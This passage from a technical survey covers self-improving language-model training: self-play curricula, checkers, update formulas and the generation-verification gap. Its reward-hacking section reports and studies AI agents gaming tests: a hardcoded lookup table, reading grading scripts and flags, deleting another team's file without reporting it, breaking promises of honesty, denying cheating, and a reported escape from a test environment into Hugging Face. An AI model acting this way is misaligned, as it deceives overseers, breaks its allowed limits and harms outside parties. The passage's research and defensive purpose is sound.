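Their own method, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, then penalizes the proposer for them. It also gives no reward for a question that is essentially the same as any of eight others from the batch. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the base model, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. But the solver learned to recognize invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol had labeled, so a good part of the fix came from outside the self-play loop.

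#### A narrowing curriculum

Even valid questions can become too similar. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted generated questions into 128 groups of related mathematics problems. The model's questions covered 89 groups before R-Zero training and 65 afterward, when a single group held 951 questions. Nearly all of these asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with a different polynomial each time.

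R-Zero's repetition penalty misses this because it compares wording. Li and colleagues found that it had split the most common type of question into 22 clusters, which made the penalty much weaker because it grows with cluster size. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly by becoming longer, which also made their wording look more varied than it was.

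Mishra's method, Prism, adds a bonus for neglected groups. It multiplies the reward for difficulty by

1 + 5 exp(−n_c / n̄),

where n_c is the recent count of questions in the group and n̄ is the average across groups. An empty group gets a factor of 6, an average one 2.8, and one with five times the average 1.03. The questions then covered 107 groups, although this is partly by design, since the same groups define both the reward and the measurement. On MATH-500, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%, a difference of seven problems. The gains on two other benchmarks were nearly 4 points. Mishra describes the R-Zero results as a new run under identical conditions, but all seven scores match the published ones exactly, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

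#### When a round adds nothing new

Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in their 15-round run of R-Zero. They fit a small language model to the questions and answers from one round and measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. If the difference is zero, the new round contains little that the previous one lacked. The difference reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked and six before the main decline began. Common signals such as output variety and the spread of rewards gave no such warning. But the measure can't distinguish useful novelty from nonsense, since both are hard to predict.

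### Self-Guided Self-Play: judging whether a problem is useful

Proofs in formal mathematics can be checked almost perfectly. A theorem and its proof are written as code in a language such as Lean, and a compiler accepts the proof only if every step is valid. This prevents wrong labels, but the proposer can still produce useless problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play in Lean for much longer than earlier studies had, and the proposer's problems still degenerated.

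Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play or SGS, has a fixed goal: to prove as many as possible of 3,323 given theorems. It uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model for writing Lean proofs. In each round:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and the Lean compiler checks them.
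3. A third copy, the Guide, scores how relevant each new theorem is to its target and how clear and natural it is.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on the product of two rewards:

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 0 if every attempt failed or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solve rate. Because the rewards are multiplied together, even a theorem of perfect difficulty gets no reward if the Guide scores it 0.

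The Guide's weights stay frozen. Its standards came partly from Bailey and colleagues, who read generated theorems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw.

#### What happened without the Guide

When the researchers removed the Guide, the proposer produced far more theorems at a difficulty the solver could learn from, but the solver proved fewer targets. Eventually, more than 80% of the new theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The new theorems' conclusions were also nearly ten times as long. A proof of such a statement needs to establish only one of the alternatives, so the difficulty probably lay in sorting through them. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets.

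Linking the proposer's theorems to unproved targets mattered even more. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results to estimate where each method would level off. They estimated that the full method would prove 67.1% of the targets, and the version without the Guide 65.5%. That gap is only slightly larger than the fit's margin of about 1.1%. After removing both the Guide and the targets in the proposer's prompt, the proposer wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

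Freezing the proposer prevented it from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, and useful ones ran out. The solver's training can also deprive the proposer of reward. With CISPO, an algorithm that compares groups of attempts as GRPO does, the solver's output quickly lost its variety. The solver then proved most theorems either always or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case.

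#### The 7B model and the 671B model

SGS passed the estimated ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its ceiling was 7% higher. It also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the reinforcement learning run never proved, though it made about twice as many attempts overall.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the target theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, did with four attempts at each. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and learned from its successes along the way, and its total included every theorem it had proved at any point. Long practice can therefore make up for size on a given set of theorems, but we can't conclude from this result that the small model would do better on new ones.

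### Survive or Collapse: filtering tasks or fixing rewards

Most attempts to stabilize self-play adjust the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of training tasks matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself.

The first was the filter, which let a program into the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without it, any readable proposal got in. The second was the solver's reward, which depended either on the true output or on how many of 16 attempts agreed with one another. The third was the proposer's reward for difficulty, which used either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

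The researchers repeated the experiments in a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows final accuracy. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python: filter on / off | Small language: filter on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% / 0.2% | 61% / 50% |
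| Claimed output | True output | – / 0.6% | – / 58% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% / 0.2% | 63% / 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% / 0.7% | 60% / 18% |

Every version learned with the filter on, including one in which neither reward used the true output. Without the filter, every version collapsed in Python, even when both rewards used the true output.

The collapses had two causes. A solver with the agreement reward can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong, and once all 16 attempts match, GRPO has no signal to correct the model. A solver with the true-output reward failed because the pool filled with programs that had no stable output. For example, some depended on the arbitrary order in which Python lists the members of a set. Such programs can't exist in the small language, and solvers with that reward stayed near their starting level there even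 without a filter.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without it. The second conclusion does not hold for the small language, where an accurate reward prevented collapse. Stability seems to require that each task have one definite answer, whether a filter or the language itself guarantees it. This is consistent with the finding that repairing R-Zero's invalid questions improved its solver.

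#### How a well-informed proposer can do harm

In Python, with the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs, although one would expect such a reward to make training safer. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts most easily converge on one answer. Because the solver is rewarded only for agreement, it reaches a shared wrong answer sooner on these programs. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 67%.

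The evidence for this effect is limited because it rests on the speed of two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, however, the better-informed proposer finished ahead, at 38% compared with 18%.

#### Small leaks and a ceiling

In the version where neither reward used the true output, the researchers also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through. At 5%, the solver's agreement reward began to drift away from its real accuracy on the training tasks, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% share, but dropped to 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over several kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting level, so the collapse wasn't visible from that average alone.

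Waiting before loosening the filter didn't help. When the researchers trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then let 5% of rejected programs through, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict filter alone. It was also lower than in the run that let 5% through from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

With a strict filter on and both rewards tied to true outputs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until step 440 as it reused old tasks, and then stagnated. In the strict-filter run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool late in training. Loosening the filter did not raise that share until training had collapsed, so Pu and colleagues suggest better control of difficulty or occasional tasks from outside. SGS does something similar by tying each new theorem to a target that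 people supplied. Lean already guaranteed that accepted proofs were valid, but the proposer still needed those targets to write theorems worth proving.

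## When models satisfy the checker instead of doing the task

Most checkers test only part of what people want, whereas the Lean compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A programming task may come with three unit tests, and a web-browsing task may come with a judge model that sees only the end of the episode. In reward hacking, a model exploits the difference between what the checker tests and what people want. For example, Cursor's agent made invalid tool calls to avoid a negative reward.

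### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose a task asks for a function that counts the ways to make n cents from coins of 1, 5 and 10 cents. The prompt includes the three tests that decide the reward: 4 cents gives 1 way, 5 cents gives 2, and 10 cents gives 4. This program passes them all:

```
def ways(n):
    return {4: 1, 5: 2, 10: 4}.get(n, 0)
```

The lookup table returns 0 for 15 cents, although the right answer is 6. Suppose the other three attempts in a GRPO group use real algorithms with bugs. One of them counts the same coins in a different order as a new way, so it returns 9 for 10 cents and fails. The lookup table gets an advantage of 0.75 and each real algorithm gets −0.25. The update makes lookup tables more likely and penalizes a program that needed only one correction.

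The use of shortcuts compounds over rounds. If training keeps only rewarded attempts, as STaR does, each round multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by the ratio of their success rates. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, the shortcut always passes, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. The odds of the shortcut then grow fivefold each round. If the success rates stay the same, the model uses it in 11% of attempts after three rounds and 76% after five. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the share after five rounds would be only 0.3%. Shortcuts spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet solve reliably, which are often the ones it most needs to practice.

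Large training runs also expose rare flaws in the checker. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so if one attempt in 100,000 exploited a flaw, that would happen about 53 times.

A judge that gives graded scores has a similar problem. Suppose an essay's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the gap between a high-scoring essay's score and the mean is error. Training on the top-scoring essays therefore rewards both good writing and whatever misled the judge, and if the judge makes the same mistakes every time, the model can learn them. This is why DeepSeek limited its use of learned preference models. Chen and colleagues argue that every self-improvement loop relies on the assumption that some signal can substitute for human judgment, so the signal's faults carry over into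 the loop.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also start to misbehave in other situations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to such models coming to treat the checker's approval as a goal separate from completing the task. A Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), describes a similar finding from Anthropic in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

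If this explanation is right, a faulty test does more damage than letting wrong programs through. Fixing the test would stop it from rewarding the shortcut, but a model that had already learned to pursue approval could look for another.

### Measuring reward-seeking

When the checker is right, a model that tries to satisfy the checker gives the same answers as one that tries to do the task. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior would change if its beliefs about what the checker rewards changed.

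Stating a new preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to change that belief, because the model may recognize a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the checker's because it thought that graders would reward that choice. The researchers instead changed the belief through fine-tuning:

1. A language model writes about 9,200 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They describe a world in which the checker rewards one behavior and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
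2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies attempt the same tasks, and the difference in their behavior shows which party has more influence.

The documents describe only what each party wants and never how AI models respond, so the model can't simply imitate a described response. The second party is there because a model that learns what the checker likes may infer that users like it too. If G is the checker, D the other party and f a behavior, the measure is

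R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D prefers f),

where R is how often the model does f. For example, if a model writes a Python list in the compact form called a comprehension in 70% of programs when the checker prefers it, and in 30% when users prefer it, the gap is 40 percentage points in the checker's favor.

The researchers first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the checker, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

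#### What happened during o3's training

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, they measured three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints followed the checker's preference more when it conflicted with another party's. Behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the checker, so the trend was not just a growing tendency to follow any preference in the documents.

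In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. In each condition, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the checker rewarded.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: checker rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: checker rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the checker rewarded completion about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The gap between the columns is more informative than the rates themselves, because both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level at the early checkpoint, probably by making honesty more prominent.

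Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the checker's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This supports the idea that cheating on tests can come with a broader tendency to follow the checker.

Someone who reads only a model's written reasoning would miss some of this behavior. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the checker in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

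#### How general the result is

The o3 trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. It concerns coding tasks and checkpoints that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so it does not show how a released model behaves. The fine-tuning documents could also favor one party in ways the researchers did not control for.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not reproduce the effect. RLVR therefore does not always produce reward-seeking, at least as this method measures it. The models and their training differ in many ways, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the result.

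### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training on many kinds of task should discourage narrow tricks, which usually fail outside one environment, but it may still encourage models to work out what the checker rewards, since that can help in every environment. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, examines this possibility with a simplified mathematical model in which each attempt uses either reasoning about the reward or task-specific skills.

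The policy gradient shows the basic mechanism. Suppose the model reasons about the reward with probability p and then succeeds at rate s₁, while its direct attempts succeed at rate s₂. The average reward is J = p s₁ + (1 − p) s₂. If θ is the log-odds of p, then

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂).

Training makes reasoning about the reward more common as long as it works better than using direct skills (s₁ > s₂). Direct skills improve with practice, and once they work equally well, training stops making this reasoning more common.

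Variety can delay that point. If a model makes 100,000 attempts in one environment, nearly all of them can train the direct skill. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each direct skill gets at most 1,000, while a general habit of reasoning about the reward can benefit from all 100,000. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to take over.

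This result assumes that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The post also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about the reward, though it calls this assumption unrealistic. One commenter objected that the post's analysis ignores how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on the same task skills, improving those skills may be the easier way to earn more reward. Varied environments would also favor useful general skills such as arithmetic.

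Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait, such as a habit of reasoning about the checker, more or less common. The framework also predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training tends to favor strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework in several training setups, but the size of the predicted effect in a large training run would depend on how much reward-seeking helps there.

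### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

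The table shows some of the published results as of early December 2026.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates describe finished products, so they combine the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety training. Telling whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered a model's rate would require checkpoints from each stage. The rates do show that frequent cheating is avoidable in these scenarios. They also vary widely within one company, from 8.0% to 62.8% across the three Google models.

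Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from files belonging to the test system. If a developer rewarded these passes in training, more than a third of the rewarded attempts would involve cheating.

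Cheating can also harm outsiders. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Defenses

#### Hidden tests

A lookup table passes the tests only if the model can see or guess the test cases. RLEF and Absolute Zero therefore keep some test cases hidden. In the coin example, a single hidden test for 15 cents would reject the lookup table.

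Hiding the tests is harder when the model is an agent that can explore its environment. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it. Self-play SWE-RL blocks two such exploits by restoring the test files and erasing the version history.

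#### Several checkers

If two checkers each miss a certain cheat 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If they miss it in the same cases, the figure stays at 10%. A second copy of the same language model with different instructions may therefore add little protection, whereas a test suite and a human reviewer are likely to make different mistakes.

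Self-Guided Self-Play is one of the few examples with a direct comparison. Its second checker, the Guide, largely stopped the proposer from writing needlessly complicated theorems but raised the estimated share of targets that the solver would eventually prove by less than two percentage points.

In nearly all the research Chen and colleagues surveyed, the signal for improvement is automatic, but people still audit the results and decide what to deploy. A human audit can catch faults that every automatic checker shares, although people can read only a small fraction of the attempts in a large run.

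#### Repaired environments

Another approach is to look for cheating during training and remove its cause. Cursor did this with both exploits it found in its coding agent. Repairs can also help a model learn the intended task, as repairing R-Zero's invalid questions helped its solver.

Developers can fix only the flaws that someone has found, and audits of the same kind of task can disagree widely. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit by NIST, a US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. In Kouremetis's own test, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The first figure is a share of logs and the second a share of passes, and the audits covered different models. Still, a developer who relied on the first figure might see little reason to look for flaws.

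#### Changed instructions

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more in response to the added instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. The models received these instructions only during the test, not in training.

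Inoculation prompting instead changes the instructions during training to explicitly permit a shortcut that the checker would reward. A model that takes the shortcut is then still following instructions, which is meant to keep it from learning that high rewards come from doing what its developers did not want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this can help well-intentioned motives compete with reward-seeking, since a model acting on either can then earn nearly the maximum reward. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy and cite evidence that it can still lead to undesirable behavior in new situations.

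Developers can also penalize cheating whenever they detect it, but the model may learn only which cheating gets detected. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against misbehavior carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of being graded.

### A fault in the environment or a result of optimization?

Cheating may come from flaws in particular environments, which developers can find and fix, as Cursor did. The low cheating rates for some models in Gray Swan's tests fit this explanation, and so does the failure to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3. Cheating may instead grow with optimization, because more capable models find flaws that weaker ones miss, and longer training gives them more chances to find them. The o3 results are the best evidence for the second explanation, although they come from one training run.

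Distinguishing reward hacking from reward-seeking makes the two views easier to reconcile. Reward hacking requires a flaw in the checker, so fixing the flaw removes the reward for it. Reward-seeking can develop even with a perfect checker, because a model that correctly works out what the checker rewards scores as well as one that tries to do the task. The two models may behave differently only later, when there is no checker or the checker is wrong. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers scale up reinforcement learning and models become more aware of how they are trained. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such motives will arise.

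Better environments are therefore worth having under either view, but a low cheating rate does not rule out reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model could behave well on any test it recognized. *Physics of RL* proposes controlled experiments that could help settle the question. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about the reward gives a known advantage, train small models on one or many of them, and measure how quickly this reasoning spreads. Repeating the experiment with flawed and repaired checkers would show how much of the effect depends on the flaws.

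## What the methods share and where they differ

All eight cases depend on a checker, so reward hacking is a risk in each of them. The table compares them in other respects.

| Case | Who sets the tasks | What checks the attempts | Form of the feedback | Where the improvement is kept | Fresh attempts each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked reasoning, STaR to DeepSeek-R1 | People | Answer key or tests | Right or wrong | Weights | Yes |
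| Programming puzzles | The model, from human examples | Python interpreter | Right or wrong | Weights | Yes |
| CodeRL | People | Unit tests | One of four grades | Weights | Yes, but only one round |
| ILQL | People, in recorded attempts | Game rules, a second model or a classifier | A number for each recorded attempt | A separate value network | No |
| GLAM | A simulator | The simulator | A number, higher for quicker success | Weights | Yes |
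| Reflexion | People | Answer key, tests or a simulator | A note the model writes after a failure | Prompt | Yes |
| SDPO and RLTF | People | Tests, or a stronger model as critic | Error messages, correct solutions or critiques | Weights | Yes |
| Self-play on software and proofs | The model | Tests or the Lean compiler | Pass or fail, and the share of attempts that pass | Weights | Yes |

The model sets its own tasks in only two cases, and in both a program can check answers to new tasks. R-Zero, whose questions were in ordinary language, had no such program and relied on majority votes.

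### What each method learns from one failed program

Suppose a task asks for the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes:

```
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

This works for lists of odd length. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5, so it fails a test. The methods would use this failure in different ways:

- Filtered training, as in STaR and the puzzle loop, deletes the program and learns nothing from it.
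- CodeRL gives it a grade of −0.3, because it runs but fails a test.
- ILQL, if it had a dataset of scored programs, would estimate the value of each token. If programs that check the list's length after sorting usually pass, the estimate would be high after the second line and drop at "return".
- Reflexion has the model write a note, such as "average the two middle numbers when the length is even", and adds it to the next prompt.
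- SDPO scores the program again with the failed test in the prompt. The teacher might give "return" a probability of 10% where the student gave it 60%, and raise "if" from 20% to 70%.
- Self-play on software can turn the broken program into a new task, with the failed test as its specification.

The failed test is the only certain fact here. CodeRL's critic, ILQL's value network, Reflexion's note and SDPO's teacher all add a model's interpretation of the failure, which may be wrong. For example, Reflexion's note could wrongly attribute the failure to the sorting. Filtered training and self-play add no interpretation, but they also don't show the model where the mistake is.

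### One update with different weights

Most of the training methods change the model through the same formula,

update = Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(wₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is the problem and the text before token wₜ. The methods differ in how they calculate the weight Aₜ. The last column below applies each formula to "return" in the median program. It assumes that CodeRL's greedy program passes, that its critic gives "failed test" a probability of 0.5 at this token, that PPO's value function expects a reward of 0.6, and that one of four attempts in the GRPO group passes.

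| Method | Weight Aₜ | Weight for "return" |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| CodeRL | (r − r_greedy) qₜ | −1.3 × 0.5 = −0.65 |
| GLAM with PPO | ρ × (reward that followed − expected reward), or 0 once clipping takes effect | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |
| GRPO | r − mean reward of the group | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| SDPO | log( probability with feedback / probability without it ) | log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8 |

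In GLAM, wₜ is a whole command instead of a token. PPO's probability ratio ρ, which GRPO also uses, is 1 in this example.

The signs of these weights matter more than their sizes, which are not comparable because each method has its own learning rate. STaR gives the correct sorting line a weight of zero, while GRPO and CodeRL give it a negative weight. PPO and SDPO can give it a positive weight while giving "return" a negative one. SDPO also gives "if" a weight of about +1.3, although the model never wrote it. Because only the weights differ, Hübotter and colleagues could implement SDPO by replacing the advantages in existing GRPO software.

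One CodeRL experiment indicates how much the choice of weight matters. Le and colleagues trained CodeT5 on human-written solutions and its own programs, and treated all of its programs as correct, which amounts to a weight of 1 for every token. Pass@1 on APPS was 1.76%. With weights based on the tests and the critic, it was 2.20%, a difference of 22 problems out of 5,000. With those weights but without the human-written solutions, it was 1.64%.

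### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps repeated updates from moving nearly all the probability to the token with the highest advantage. For a single choice among actions a with known advantages A(a), the objective is

Σ π(a) A(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before training. To find the best π, define

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp( A(a)/β ) / Z,

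where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for A(a) gives β log( π\*(a)/π_ref(a) ) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is the reference policy multiplied by exp(A/β) and rescaled.

Suppose the reference model gives "if" a probability of 20% and "return" 80%, and their advantages are 0.4 and −0.1. With β = 1, the best policy gives "if" a probability of 29%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.2 raises that to 75%.

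ILQL's decoding rule has the same form, with the behavior model as the reference and a multiplier equal to 1/β. A training method approaches π\* through many small updates, while ILQL calculates its version directly each time it picks a token. The two match exactly only for a single choice with given values, because over a whole text the values would also have to include the KL penalties for later tokens, which ILQL's values leave out.

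Snell and colleagues suspect that the exponential worked less well as a training weight because it makes the gradients highly variable. With a multiplier of 8, a token with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 55, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.02, so a few tokens dominate the update.

STaR's filter is a limiting case of the same formula. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering and KL-penalized training as two ways of reweighting a model's answers. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. As β approaches 0, only correct answers remain, as with STaR's filter.

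SDPO also maximizes a reward, but the reward comes from the teacher rather than the checker. Hübotter and colleagues show that its loss is equivalent to rewarding each token with the log-probability that the better-informed teacher assigns it, plus a bonus for keeping the output varied. A token therefore gets a high reward if the teacher assigns it a high probability, whether or not the program passes.

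This mathematics does not apply to Reflexion, which computes no gradient and updates no weights. The function π stays the same and only its input changes, so the next attempt comes from π(· | x, note) instead of π(· | x). SDPO's teacher, π(· | x, f), has the same form, with the feedback f in place of the note.

### When the model is its own checker

In all eight cases, at least part of the signal comes from outside the model. A model can also judge its own answers and train on the ones it accepts. This helps only if it is better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues call the difference the generation-verification gap:

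gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 45 correct and 30 wrong. So 60% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 50% of all answers, a gap of 10 points. If it accepted 90% of both kinds, the gap would be zero.

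The researchers tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The models sampled 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. The table shows results for Qwen2 models on trivia questions and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Trivia: accuracy / gap in points | Sudoku: accuracy / gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% / 0.0 | 0.6% / 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% / +0.8 | 2.1% / −0.1 |
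| 72 billion | 41.5% / +0.3 | 8.8% / +17.0 |

Judging a trivia answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, so no model gained much. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could check it well enough to benefit. When Qwen2 72B rejected the Sudoku answers it judged wrong, the remaining answers were nearly three times as accurate as the full set.

Song, Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen1.5 models on their own accepted answers to GSM8K questions for several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly with 72 billion parameters as with 7 billion. The share of problems the models solved at least once in many attempts also fell. With some ways of judging answers, larger models had a larger gap relative to the errors they still made. Larger models therefore seem able to gain more from a round, but they don't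 seem to have more useful rounds.

The gap measures self-improvement better than the change in accuracy does, because training can also raise accuracy by teaching a model the required answer format. This is why first-round accuracy rose by more than the gap in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

#### Newer evidence

Recent models can still gain from judging their own answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had Qwen3-4B write eight solutions to each question and keep only those that passed its own repeated checks. Training on these solutions raised the model's scores on two mathematics competitions, by 10.0 points on AIME 2026, equivalent to three problems, and by 6.7 points on HMMT. This is compatible with *Mind the Gap*, which found useful gains in early rounds and a limit on later ones.

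An outside checker still works better than having the model judge its own answers. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the largest gains on Knights and Knaves puzzles came from adding a final round with true labels. When the model judged its own answers, it mainly became more confident in solutions it already favored.

Training could in principle widen the gap again. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check answers also makes it better at producing them, while training it to produce answers does not improve its checking. This would help a loop without an outside checker only if the model could learn to check without an answer key.

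Even a little outside information can help models improve. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

### Getting better at improving

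A model can solve more problems after each round without getting better at improving, which would require each round to make later rounds more productive. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some open-ended scale, and each later round adds m times as much as the one before. After ten rounds, the total gain is about 45 points if m = 0.8, 100 if m = 1, and 159 if m = 1.1. With m = 0.8, the total can never exceed 50, however many rounds follow. Recursive self-improvement, in the strong sense, requires m to stay above 1 without people supplying the improvements.

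In all eight cases, people designed the update rule, and it stays fixed while the model changes. A few systems also train part of the improvement process. A self-play proposer learns to set more useful tasks, and the editor in *Learning to Self-Evolve* learns to write better instructions, but a fixed algorithm trains both the proposer and the editor.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested whether gains from repeated STaR rounds compound. Qwen3-4B learned to write small text-editing programs, each from two examples of input and output, and an exact interpreter checked the programs. Strozzi would have counted the gains as compounding if they grew from round to round, or if the trained model solved more tasks than the original could with many attempts.

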